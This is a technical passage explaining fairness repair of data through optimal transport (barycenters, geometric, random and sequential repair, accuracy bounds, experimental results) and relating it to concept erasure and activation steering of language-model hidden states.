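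Del Barrio and colleagues use the barycenter, the distribution that minimizes the sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. For a single feature, the barycenter's value at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' values. If 30 percent of the applicants are women, the score at the rank in the example is 0.3 × 750 + 0.7 × 500 = 575. Women at that rank lose 175 points and men gain 75, because the smaller group's distance has less weight in the sum. When the groups are equally large, the barycenter is again the midpoint.

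The best target also depends on how one measures change. In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) repair a model's outputs as well as its inputs. They recommend squared distances when the model predicts a number, and unsquared distances for yes-or-no decisions, because these lead to the fewest changed decisions on average. With 30 percent women, unsquared distances would put the target score at 500, so only the women's scores would change.

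Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, suggest using the feature's distribution in the whole population as the target, so that later users of the data still see the feature's original spread. In the SAT example with equal groups, this target has a standard deviation of about 109, compared with 75 for the barycenter. They point out that the choice of target makes no difference to programs that use only the order of the values, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

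### When separate repairs fail

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately. Each feature then has the same distribution in every group, but the joint distribution of the features may still differ between groups.

Suppose applicants in groups A and B take two tests, and each score is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The two scores have a correlation of +0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B. Repairing each score separately changes nothing, because each already has the same distribution in both groups. Yet anyone can still guess an applicant's group by multiplying the two scores and choosing A if the product is positive and B if it is negative.

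For two such scores with correlation ρ, the probability of opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π, which is about 0.205 when ρ is 0.8. The guess is therefore wrong for 20.5 percent of group A and, by symmetry, the same share of group B, so the balanced error rate is 0.205. No predictor can do better, because a pair of scores is more likely in A than in B exactly when the two scores have a positive product. The total variation distance is therefore 0.59. A company that called back everyone whose scores had the same sign would select 79.5 percent of A and 20.5 percent of B.

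LEACE would also leave these scores unchanged, because the groups have the same averages. Steering methods that edit each entry of a hidden state separately, discussed below, have the same weakness.

### Moving whole cases

Del Barrio and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all of a person's features as one point and moving the point as a whole. They use the optimal transport map, the rule that turns one distribution into another while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. For one feature, this map sends each value to the value of equal rank in the other distribution. Several features have no single order, so the map has to be found by minimizing that average directly. If the starting distribution is continuous, exactly one such map exists.

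With two groups, one map is enough to find the barycenter. Let T be the optimal transport map from A to B, and let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of the population. Each case in A moves to

π_A x + π_B T(x)

In the example with equally large groups, this works out to a simple formula for group A:

- new first score = (4 × first − 2 × second)/3
- new second score = (4 × second − 2 × first)/3

The formulas for group B are the same, but with plus signs. After the repair, the two scores are uncorrelated in both groups, each score has a variance of 0.8, and their product no longer gives any information about the group.

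Repairing all features together can change the order of people within a group on a single feature. For example, if one person in group A has scores of 1 and 1 and another has scores of 1.2 and 2, the second person has the higher first score before the repair. Afterwards, the second person's first score is 0.27 and the first person's is 0.67, because the formula subtracts part of the second score, which is higher for the second person. An employer who looks at only one feature could therefore rank two people from the same group in the wrong order.

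### Splitting cases

A map sends each case to one place, which is often impossible with a finite dataset. Del Barrio and colleagues illustrate this with groups of four and seven people. Each person carries 1/4 of the weight in the first group and 1/7 in the second. The weight of the first person in the group of four must therefore be split, with 1/7 going to the first of the seven and the remaining 3/28 to the second.

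One option is to move each person to the average of their destinations. This produces four repaired points for one group and seven for the other, and a classifier can exploit the difference. Del Barrio and colleagues achieve an exact repair by splitting each person into weighted copies. In their example, the copies of both groups occupy the same ten points with the same weights.

Yes-or-no features cause a similar difficulty. Suppose 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have a degree. A rule that treats all men with a degree alike cannot lower the men's share to 50 percent. Johndrow and Lum solve this by giving each person a random rank within the range for their value. Men without a degree cover the lowest 40 percent of ranks, so men with one get a random rank between 0.4 and 1. If the target gives a degree to everyone ranked above 0.5, one in six men with a degree loses it in the repaired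 data, and one in six women without a degree gains one.

Two men with identical records can then have different records after the repair. To limit the effect on individuals, Johndrow and Lum create 50 repaired datasets and average the predictions from all of them.

A transport plan between samples also gives no rule for people outside the samples, a problem that returns below with new data.

### Repairing features in sequence

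Johndrow and Lum also address the failure of separate repairs. They put the features in some order and repair the first by its rank within each group. They then repair each later feature by its rank among people who have the same group and the same values of the features already repaired. Each repaired feature is then independent of the group and the earlier repaired features, so all of them together are independent of the group.

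In the example with correlations of ±0.8, the first score stays as it is. For group A the second score becomes

(second − 0.8 × first)/0.6

Group B has a plus sign instead. The new second score measures how far a person is above or below what their group and first score would predict. This hides the group completely, but a user who treats the column as an ordinary test score will misread it. The sequence also changes people's scores more than necessary, with an average squared change of 0.8, twice that of the optimal transport repair.

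The general form of this method is the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement. Peyré explains that its result depends on the order of the features and that it usually changes the data more than necessary. It approximates what optimal transport would do if it weighted changes to the first feature far more heavily than changes to the second, and so on down the list.

Johndrow and Lum compared separate and sequential repair on 10,000 artificial cases in which one feature's effect on another differed by group. Separate repair reduced the difference between the groups' predictions but left one group with many more very high predictions. Sequential repair made the groups' distributions of predictions nearly identical.

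They then used the method on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether police would rearrest a defendant within two years. The protected attribute was race, and the six features were age, sex, earlier adult offenses and three counts of juvenile charges. When they left race out but didn't repair the other features, a random forest predicted much higher risks for Black defendants than for others. After the repair, the predictions had almost the same distribution for every race.

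The model lost little accuracy. Johndrow and Lum found that its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in the county. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who was rearrested than to a randomly chosen person who was not.

However, the errors shifted between groups. The table shows how often the model predicted a new arrest for people who were not arrested again.

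| Defendants | Race left out | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 24% | 18% |
| White | 13% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 12% | 19% |

White and Hispanic defendants could reasonably object. Johndrow and Lum reply that arrests are a biased measure of crime, because police arrest Black drug users far more often than white ones, although Black and white people use drugs at similar rates. If so, some of the apparent errors may not be errors, but we can't tell from the data how many.

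The method would be hard to use on hidden states. Each step needs an accurate model of one feature given all the earlier ones, and Johndrow and Lum advise against building these models automatically. They fitted six models by hand and checked each one. A hidden state with 4,000 entries would need 4,000 models, and the last would take 3,999 entries as inputs.

### A bound on lost accuracy

Repairing features can remove information that a program needs. Del Barrio and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage when the target is the barycenter:

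extra error ≤ 2√2 · K · √(π₀π₁) · W₂

The symbols have the following meanings.

- The extra error is the lowest error rate that any program can reach with the repaired features, minus the lowest that any program can reach with the original features and the group.
- π₀ and π₁ are the two groups' shares of the population.
- W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance between the groups that uses squares. It is the square root of the least average squared distance that cases must move to turn one group into the other.
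- K limits how sharply the outcome depends on the features. If two people in the same group are a distance d apart, their chances of a positive outcome differ by at most K·d.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. For a person whose chance of a positive outcome is η, the best prediction is "yes" if η is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The opposite prediction raises the probability of error by |2η − 1|.
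2. Now apply the same rule to the repaired features. If the repair moves a person by a distance d, the chance that the rule uses changes by at most K·d. The prediction can flip only if η was within K·d of 1/2, so the extra error is at most 2K·d.
3. Averaged over everyone, the extra error is at most 2K times the average distance moved. That average is never more than the square root of the average squared distance.
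4. On the way to the barycenter, the first group covers a fraction π₁ of the distance to the second, and the second covers a fraction π₀ of the distance to the first. The average squared distance is therefore π₀π₁²W₂² + π₁π₀²W₂². Since π₀ + π₁ = 1, this equals π₀π₁W₂², and its square root is √(π₀π₁)·W₂.

This gives 2K·√(π₀π₁)·W₂, which is slightly tighter than the stated bound. The extra √2 in the stated bound comes from bounding the two groups separately before combining them. The last line of the argument in the 2018 preprint mistakenly gives √2·K·π₀π₁·W₂², omitting the square root and a factor of 2.

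The bound also needs an assumption that the theorem omits. The bound holds if the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, the rule in the second step may need to use the person's group, which a program given only repaired features doesn't have. Suppose men and women are equally numerous and have identical features, but past recruiters called back every man and no woman. W₂ is zero, so the bound allows no loss. Yet a program without access to sex would be wrong half the time, while one with access would never be wrong.

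Few people would regret the lost accuracy in that case, since it came from copying discrimination. Feldman and colleagues argue more generally that a less accurate program may be the desired result of repair when the original decisions were discriminatory.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be loose. In the SAT example, W₂ is √(150² + 50²), or about 158 points. Suppose the groups are equally large and 100 more points raise the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, so K is 0.001. The bound then allows up to 22 percentage points of extra error. It is mainly useful for choosing a target, because the barycenter minimizes it. Del Barrio and colleagues treat the bound as a guideline.

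### Losses in the experiments

Feldman and colleagues measured the actual loss on the three datasets they used to test their certificate. For the firefighters, whose exam led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the protected attribute was race and the outcome was a combined score of at least 70 percent. For the German credit applicants, the protected attribute was age, split at 25, where earlier researchers had found the most discrimination. For the US income data, the protected attribute was sex and the outcome was an income above $50,000.

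They dropped columns with unordered categories, which their method cannot rank, and rescaled the others from 0 to 1. They repaired each column separately, in steps from no repair to full repair. They measured how useful the data remained as 1 minus the balanced error rate for predicting the outcome, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

In all three datasets, repair raised the ratio of selection rates from below 0.8 to above it. Full repair lowered usefulness only from about 74 to 72 percent on the income data, but from about 72 to 50 percent on the German data, where the classifier became no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the outcomes recorded in the German dataset explain the drop, and note that other fairness methods lost accuracy there too. They did not test this explanation, so we can't predict from the experiment whether repair would remove a little of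 the usefulness on a new dataset or all of it.

They also repaired the income data for sex and race together, using four groups such as white women and non-white men. The loss was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for sex or race alone. The dataset is so large that even the smallest group had enough people to estimate ranks well.

They compared repair with three earlier fairness methods and found that, at every level of fairness, some repaired version of the data gave higher accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from their logistic regression rather than from repair. Even on the original data, it did much better than the logistic regression in the earlier work, perhaps because they gave both outcomes equal weight in training.

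Del Barrio and colleagues compared separate repair with joint repair on the income data. They trained two classifiers on five numerical features of 27,325 people, then repaired the features of 2,500 others and looked at how the predictions changed. The ratio in the table is the women's rate of high-income predictions divided by the men's.

| Repair | Logistic regression, error | Ratio | Random forest, error | Ratio |
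|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Jointly, without splitting people | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Jointly, with splitting | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Joint repair with splitting has the lowest error of the three repairs and, by construction, a ratio of exactly 1. Its advantage is less certain than it looks because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the other ratios all include 1, and with 2,500 people each error rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

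The random forest's result matters more for language models. Its error rose by at least 3.7 points under every repair, while the error of the logistic regression with splitting hardly changed. Neither classifier was trained on repaired data, just as the later layers of a language model are not trained on edited hidden states. The experiment doesn't separate the error caused by this mismatch from the error caused by the information that repair removes. Separating them would require retraining the forest on repaired data.

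### Moving only one group

A company that buys its screening program from a vendor may be unable to retrain it. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) proposes a repair for this situation that leaves the program unchanged and alters only the features of the disadvantaged group, meaning the group with the worse value on a chosen measure. Of the repair methods described here, this one is closest to activation steering.

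An obvious target for the disadvantaged group is the other group's distribution. Moving the group there equalizes the selection rates if the program sees only the features, but it can make other measures worse, because a feature may have a different meaning in each group. Wang and colleagues construct an example with two yes-or-no features and a program that predicts "yes" whenever the second feature is present. That feature makes a positive outcome more likely in the advantaged group and less likely in the disadvantaged group. The false positive rate, the share of people with a negative outcome for whom the program predicts "yes", is 25.1 percentage points higher in the disadvantaged group. Giving that group the other's distribution increases the gap to 43.6 points. A different target, in which few people have the second feature, eliminates the gap.

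Their method searches for such a target. For each person in the disadvantaged group, it estimates whether adding more people with the same features would widen or narrow the gap. It gives more weight to people whose features would narrow the gap, draws a new sample with these weights, and repeats until the gap stops shrinking. Optimal transport then supplies a randomized rule that changes the group's original features into those of the final sample. A user can set a very high penalty for changes that make no sense, such as altering someone's marital status.

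Wang and colleagues tested the method on the US income data with a separate repair for each measure. The false negative rate is the share of people with high incomes whom the program wrongly predicts to have low incomes. Gaps are in percentage points, and the AUC is for the group that the repair moves.

| Measure | Group moved | Gap before | Gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
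| Selection rate | Women | 17.8 | −0.7 | 0.895 | 0.758 |
| False negative rate | Women | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| False positive rate | Men | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.829 | 0.714 |

The repairs nearly eliminated all three gaps. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minor, which is reasonable for the false negative rate repair but not for the other two. Equalizing selection rates made the program much worse at telling which women had high incomes, because 39 percent of the women in that repair's target are married, compared with 18 percent in the original data. The repair would therefore have to give many unmarried women the record of a married one.

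Wang and colleagues point out that the random rule also has a practical drawback, because someone who applies for a loan several times could receive different decisions on the same information. Their method exposes only the disadvantaged group to this uncertainty and improves that group's results on average, though an individual member can still end up worse off.

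## Partial repair: what a fraction of the change achieves

Full repair left Feldman and colleagues' classifier no better than guessing on the German credit data. The owner of such data might accept some remaining bias in return for a usable classifier. Partial repair moves the groups only part of the way toward each other, by an amount λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). Feldman and colleagues proposed two versions, combinatorial and geometric repair. Del Barrio and colleagues added random repair after finding that geometric repair can leave the groups perfectly distinguishable until it is nearly complete.

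### Values, positions and coin tosses

Geometric repair moves every case a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. If T(x) is the fully repaired value of x, then

repaired x = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

In the SAT example, full repair gives 625 to both the woman with 750 and the man with 500. With λ = 0.5, she gets 687.5 and he gets 562.5, so the gap shrinks from 250 points to 125. Feldman and colleagues prove that each group's distribution moves a fraction λ of the Wasserstein distance to its fully repaired version, and that the order of people within a group stays the same.

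Combinatorial repair works with positions in a list. For a person at a given rank, it lists the values that every group has at that rank, in increasing order. If the person's own value is at position p and the median is at position m, the person receives the value at position

(1 − λ)p + λm, rounded down

Every new value is one that some group already has, which suits columns where only whole numbers make sense. But the rounding can change the order within a group. Suppose applicants come from five schools, whose scores at the 50th percentile are 400, 420, 450, 590 and 600. With λ = 0.5, the applicant with 600 moves from position 5 to position 4 and gets 590. At the 51st percentile the scores are 401, 421, 451, 602 and 605, and the applicant from the same school has 602, at position 4. This applicant moves to position 3.5, which rounds down to 3, and gets 451 despite having scored higher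 than the first applicant.

Feldman and colleagues conjecture that combinatorial repair makes data steadily fairer as λ grows. In their experiments, combinatorial and geometric repair produced about the same selection ratios and usefulness at every λ. Some partial repairs gave the minority the higher selection rate, which Feldman and colleagues count as unfair to the majority.

Random repair tosses a biased coin for each case:

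repaired x = T(x) with probability λ, and x otherwise

With λ = 0.5, the woman who scored 750 is equally likely to get 625 or keep her score. Under random repair, any given classifier's error rate is (1 − λ) times its error rate on the original data plus λ times its error rate on the fully repaired data.

### The objection to geometric repair

Del Barrio and colleagues object that geometric repair moves data according to Wasserstein distance, while predictability depends on total variation distance. They illustrate this with uniform distributions. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 2 and 3 in group A and between −3 and −2 in group B, and the groups are equally large. The barycenter then runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

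| λ | Group A after geometric repair | Group B after geometric repair | Total variation, geometric | Total variation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | −3 to −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.75 | −1.75 to −0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.8, geometric repair has closed four fifths of the gap, but a predictor can still identify the group every time from the sign of the number. At λ = 0.9, the best predictor has a balanced error rate of 0.25. If the groups start farther apart, perfect prediction remains possible at higher values of λ, and a large enough starting gap allows it at any λ below 1.

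Geometric repair brings two people of equal rank in different groups closer but gives them the same value only at λ = 1. A predictor can use any difference that remains, however small. Random repair sends a share λ of each group to the same distribution. Those shares cancel when we compare the groups, so the total variation distance between the groups is 1 − λ times what it was. Del Barrio and colleagues prove the slightly looser result that this distance is at most 1 − λ.

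That protection is uneven, though. At λ = 0.8, random repair leaves a fifth of the cases unchanged. In this example, their values all lie outside the common range, so anyone who sees those values can identify the group with certainty.

Geometric repair can make the group easier to predict. Suppose men have from 0 to 9 years of experience, women have from 1 to 10, and every whole number of years is equally common within each group. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.1. At each rank the women have one more year, so geometric repair with λ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to every man's figure and subtracts 0.25 from every woman's. All the men's figures then end in .25 and all the women's in .75, which raises the distance to 1. Feldman and colleagues used two linear classifiers and a simple Bayesian one, none of which could use such a pattern.

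The objection is much weaker when the groups overlap heavily before repair. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations and averages six standard deviations apart, λ = 0.8 leaves a total variation distance of 0.45 under geometric repair and 0.20 under random repair. If the averages are only one standard deviation apart, the distances are 0.080 and 0.077.

The difference was moderate on real data. Del Barrio and colleagues applied both repairs to the US income data, again without retraining the classifiers, and averaged the random repair's results over 100 runs. They recorded how much repair it took for the confidence interval of the selection ratio to reach 0.8.

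| Classifier | Repair | λ needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.3 | 20.7% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| Random forest | Random | 0.5 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.5 | 20.8% |

Random repair did better than geometric repair for logistic regression. For the random forest, random repair had a lower error but needed just as much repair, and geometric repair produced better ratios at higher values of λ. Total variation therefore didn't predict which repair would work better for a particular classifier.

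### Averaging over every threshold

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) give the best defense of geometric repair in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*. They repair a model's scores instead of its inputs. A lender, for instance, might score applicants from 0 to 1, approve everyone above a threshold, and change the threshold later. The researchers therefore measure unfairness by the gap in selection rates averaged over all thresholds, and prove that geometric repair multiplies this average by exactly 1 − λ.

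The proof uses the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. The vertical distance between the curves at a threshold is the gap in selection rates, and the horizontal distance at a given rank is the difference between the groups' scores. Adding up either kind of distance gives the same area, which is the Wasserstein distance. Geometric repair multiplies every horizontal distance by 1 − λ, so it multiplies the area by 1 − λ too.

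In the uniform example, the selection gap averaged over thresholds from −3 to 3 falls from 5/6 before the repair to 1/6 at λ = 0.8, the promised reduction to a fifth. But the gap can still be extreme at the one threshold that somebody uses. With that repair, a company that set its threshold at 0 would select everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues extend the method to other measures, such as the true positive rate, the share of qualified people (those with a good outcome) whom the model selects. They prove that the average gap for each measure is a convex function of λ, meaning that its graph never bends downward. Each person's score changes linearly with λ, so the difference between equally ranked qualified people in the two groups does too. The absolute value of that difference is convex, and so is an average of convex functions. A simple search over λ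 therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. The best λ may be below 1, because full repair aligns the groups as a whole and can overshoot for their qualified members.

They tested this on two datasets of US incomes, with ten trials each. They used logistic regression for race and a support vector machine, another standard classifier, for sex.

| Attribute and measure | Average gap | Gap at the worst threshold | AUC |
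|---|---|---|---|
| Race, true positive rate | 0.219 → 0.025 | 0.430 → 0.068 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Race, both error rates | 0.142 → 0.021 | 0.299 → 0.055 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Sex, true positive rate | 0.065 → 0.014 | 0.114 → 0.042 | 0.884 → 0.882 |
| Sex, both error rates | 0.035 → 0.032 | 0.077 → 0.079 | 0.884 → 0.882 |

For race, the best λ was about 0.73 for the true positive rate and 0.75 for both error rates. The gap at the worst threshold also fell sharply at these values, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the last row, the original gap was already small and the repair changed almost nothing. Feldman and colleagues' repair of the inputs reached the same average gap in true positive rates for sex, but its AUC was only 0.769, so editing the single score lowered AUC far less here than editing every column used to compute it.

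### Whether the trade-off is the best possible

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also state that geometric repair is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other set of scores has a smaller average selection gap without a greater loss of accuracy. They measure accuracy by closeness to the original model's scores, so the result does not guarantee anything about errors on true outcomes.

The result also requires groups of equal size. In the SAT example with 30 percent women, repair to the barycenter changes scores by an average of 105 points at the rank we followed. Moving only the women's scores removes the same gap with an average change of 75 points.

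Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, avoid the problem by squaring both quantities. They measure the cost as the average squared distance from the best possible prediction, and unfairness as the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances from the groups to their barycenter. They prove that moving the best prediction part of the way to the barycenter is then optimal, whatever the groups' sizes. In terms of λ:

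- cost = λ² × the cost of full repair
- remaining unfairness = (1 − λ)² × the original unfairness

Halving the unfairness takes λ ≈ 0.29 and less than 9 percent of the cost of full repair. Much of this apparent efficiency comes from the squaring, since the same repair closes only 29 percent of the gap between the groups' scores at each rank. Someone who cares about the gap itself would judge the repair much less favorably.

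### Why the two distances disagree

Total variation and Wasserstein distance each limit how differently a function can treat two groups, but they cover different functions. For any function f with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability of a callback,

|average of f in A − average of f in B| ≤ TV(A, B)

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality applies when f changes gradually. If moving a case by one unit never changes f by more than L, then

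|average of f in A − average of f in B| ≤ L × W₁(A, B)

W₁ is the ordinary, unsquared Wasserstein distance. In the uniform example it is 5 before the repair and 1 at λ = 0.8. If a one-unit change in the input changes the chance of a callback by at most 0.1 (L = 0.1), the groups' callback rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points before the repair and 10 points after it. A rule that jumps from "no" to "yes" at 0 has no finite L, so the inequality does not limit the difference in callback rates under that rule.

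Chzhen and Schreuder regard total variation's extreme sensitivity to small changes as its major drawback. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, prefer Wasserstein distance because they want a measure of income inequality to approach zero as the difference in incomes does. If everyone in one group earns $50,000 and everyone in the other earns $50,001, the Wasserstein distance is one dollar, while the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

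Whether this sensitivity is a flaw depends on how the data will be used. A fixed scoring formula that barely responds to a one-dollar difference will treat the two groups almost identically, but a new classifier trained to identify the group can use that difference to tell them apart. Del Barrio and colleagues' objection therefore holds for data released to the public, while Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' defense holds when the use is known and its outcome changes gradually with the score.

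### Probes and later layers

Total variation is the relevant measure for an outside probe, because researchers train the probe after the edit and it can multiply a tiny remaining difference by a very large weight. In the uniform example, even a linear probe identifies the group perfectly at λ = 0.8. Random repair doesn't achieve linear guardedness either, because both repairs shrink the difference between the groups' averages to 1 − λ of its original size, and guardedness requires a difference of zero. Hiding a concept from future probes therefore requires full repair.

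The later layers of a language model are closer to the fixed scoring formula, since their weights stay the same when a developer edits the hidden states. Some steering methods already apply geometric repair to hidden states. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) replaces each internal value a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where T(a) is the value's counterpart in the target distribution. *HyperTransport* (2026), which steers image generators, describes intermediate values of λ as progressively closing the gap to the target. That is true of Wasserstein distance, but the uniform example shows that total variation may not fall at all. Developers have a reason to stop short of the target, because stronger steering reduces fluency, as *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes for toxicity.

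Fixed weights don't guarantee a gradual response, however. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* by replacing the hidden state after the first layer, at the last position, with a mixture of two texts' states. They shifted the mixture from one text's state to the other's in 50 steps and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved.

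For texts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar texts, such as two that differed only in whether they used "mist" or "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. Blending after the seventh layer of one model gave a smoother curve but still a clear jump near the middle.

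The largest model in these tests had 7 billion parameters, and Janiak and colleagues mention Google's Gemma as a notable exception. They also blended individual texts, whereas a repair moves whole groups. If edits to groups behave similarly, the later layers are a fixed reader with a very large L in some places. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality would still hold, but its bound would be loose, and λ would be a poor guide to the effect on the output. An edit with λ = 0.4 might have no effect while one with λ = 0.6 had nearly the full effect. Full erasure would also be problematic, because with two equally common classes it moves hidden states to the midpoint, close to where the output jumped in the tests.

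### Behaviors that must never occur

Random repair suits hiring better than safety. An employer who wants similar callback rates across groups can leave a fifth of the records unchanged, because the rates are averages over many people. Leaving a fifth of the model's answers unedited would not be acceptable to a developer who wants it never to give instructions for making a weapon.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If the model tosses a new coin for each request and λ is 0.8, a user who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of reaching the unedited model at least once. Raising λ to 0.99 only delays the problem, since a user who asks 100 times still has a 63 percent chance. Tossing the coin for each word or word fragment instead, with λ at 0.8, would leave about 20 positions unedited in an answer of 100. Tossing it once per user would stop repeated attempts from helping but would give some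 users the unedited model permanently.

Geometric repair moves every case part of the way, so its success depends on where the harmful behavior begins. Suppose the hidden states of harmful requests range from 2 to 3, like group A, and a geometric repair with λ = 0.8 moves them to between 0 and 1. If the model misbehaves only above 1, geometric repair stops the behavior completely, while random repair leaves it in a fifth of cases. If the model misbehaves above 0, geometric repair stops almost none of the behavior, and random repair leaves it in 60 percent of cases because half of the fully repaired states still lie above 0. The barycenter is then the wrong target whatever the λ, and the developer has to move the harmful states further, into the region where the harmless ones lie.

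## Steering as one-sided repair of hidden states

Steering moves toxic hidden states to where the harmless ones lie, whereas full repair moves both groups to their barycenter. Singh and colleagues base their theory of steering on this one-sided target because erasing toxicity does not ensure that a model writes harmless text.

Suppose one number in the hidden state stands for toxicity. It is 0 for every clean text and 2 for every toxic one, and the model writes an insult whenever the number is above 0.8. If the developer fits LEACE, the linear erasure method, to equal numbers of clean and toxic texts, it sets this number to the overall average of 1 in every hidden state. No probe can then detect toxicity, but the model writes an insult for every text. If only a tenth of the texts had been toxic, the average would have been 0.2 and the insults would have stopped. The effect of erasure on the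 output can therefore depend on the mix of texts the developer collected.

Steering toward the clean class moves the toxic states to 0 and leaves the clean ones in place, whatever the proportion of each. The two classes coincide again, so a probe can't tell them apart here either.

The one-sided target requires more movement, but often not much more. Let v be the difference of means, pointing from toxic to clean, and let p be the share of toxic states. Shifting both classes to the overall average moves the states an average squared distance of p(1 − p)|v|². Shifting only the toxic class to the clean average raises this to p|v|², which is twice as much if half the states are toxic, but only 1 percent more if one in a hundred is. The fairness repair by Wang and colleagues is also one-sided, since it moves only the disadvantaged group.

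### The difference of means

Singh and colleagues look for the smallest edit that leaves clean states unchanged and gives both classes the same average. They allow any edit that multiplies the toxic states by a matrix and adds a constant. The smallest edit that meets both conditions is the shift by v, which other researchers were already using without a theoretical reason.

1. Let d be the change that an edit makes to a toxic state. The averages match only if d averages to v.
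2. The average of |d|² equals |v|² plus the average of |d − v|².
3. The last term is zero only if every toxic state moves by exactly v.

This argument does not require the edit to be a matrix, so no edit that moves only one class can equalize the averages with less movement. The argument also shows that full repair, meaning any map that gives the toxic states the clean distribution, moves them on average by v, the difference of means. More complicated maps differ only in how the movement of individual states varies around that average.

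*MidSteer* (2026), which derives a family of minimal steering edits, states the condition as zero covariance between the hidden state and the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept that is present in a fraction p of the examples, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the class averages, so requiring it to be zero is the same as requiring the class averages to be equal.

The edit applies only to toxic states, so the method needs a way to identify them. A table of applicants includes each person's sex, but hidden states have no such labels while the model is generating text. In their experiments on biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender, with 96.8 percent accuracy on development data, and moved the states it assigned to one gender. For generated text, they moved a state if it was closer to the toxic average than to the clean one.

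The most common form of steering skips this step and adds v to every state. In the example above, this moves toxic states from 2 to 0 and clean states from 0 to −2. The model stops writing insults, but the classes are as far apart as before, and a newly trained probe can still separate them perfectly. Adding the same vector to every state can change what a model writes, but it doesn't erase any information from the states. It also moves clean states to a region where the model may never have had any.

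### Matching covariances as well

Two classes with the same average can still differ in spread and in how the entries of their hidden states vary together. A covariance matrix records both. Singh and colleagues therefore derive another edit, which they call MiMiC, that gives the toxic class the clean class's covariance matrix as well as its average. A toxic state h becomes

new h = μ₀ + M(h − μ₁)

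Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the toxic and clean averages. With Σ₁ and Σ₀ as the covariance matrices, which must have full rank, the matrix M is

M = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

The formula looks forbidding, but it solves a simple problem.

1. The new covariance matrix is MΣ₁Mᵀ, and it has to equal Σ₀. Many matrices satisfy this, because we can rotate the result in ways that leave Σ₀ unchanged.
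2. Write tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared change to a toxic state is |v|² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀ − 2 tr(MΣ₁).
3. Only the last term depends on M. It adds up the covariances between each entry's old and new values, so the smallest change comes from the M that keeps new values as closely tied to old ones as the constraint allows. The formula gives that M.

With a single feature, M is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The edit is then a straight line like the ones in the SAT example, but it maps to the other group instead of to the midpoint.

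Optimal transport has to match the whole distribution, not only its mean and covariance matrix. But any way of pairing toxic states with clean ones has an average squared distance of the same form, |v|² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀ minus twice the total covariance between partners. For given covariance matrices, M makes that total as large as possible, so no transport plan can have a smaller average squared distance than MiMiC. If both classes are normally distributed, MiMiC also matches the whole distribution, because the mean and covariance matrix determine a normal distribution. MiMiC is then the optimal transport map, a result that Singh and colleagues credit to Knott and Smith in 1984. If the covariance matrices are also equal, M changes nothing and only the shift by v remains. Shifting by the difference of means is therefore an exact one-sided repair when the classes are normal and differ only in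 their means.

MiMiC also addresses the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found in debiased word vectors. The average squared distance between two random states is 2 tr Σ if they come from the same class and tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀ + |v|² if they come from different classes, where Σ is a class's covariance and v is the difference between the class means. Once the means and covariances match, these distances are equal, so members of a class are on average no closer to each other than to outsiders. Small neighborhoods could still share a label, but in a test on 1,000 biographies, about 52 percent of each one's 128 nearest neighbors had the same gender after MiMiC, which is close to chance.

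### The first results

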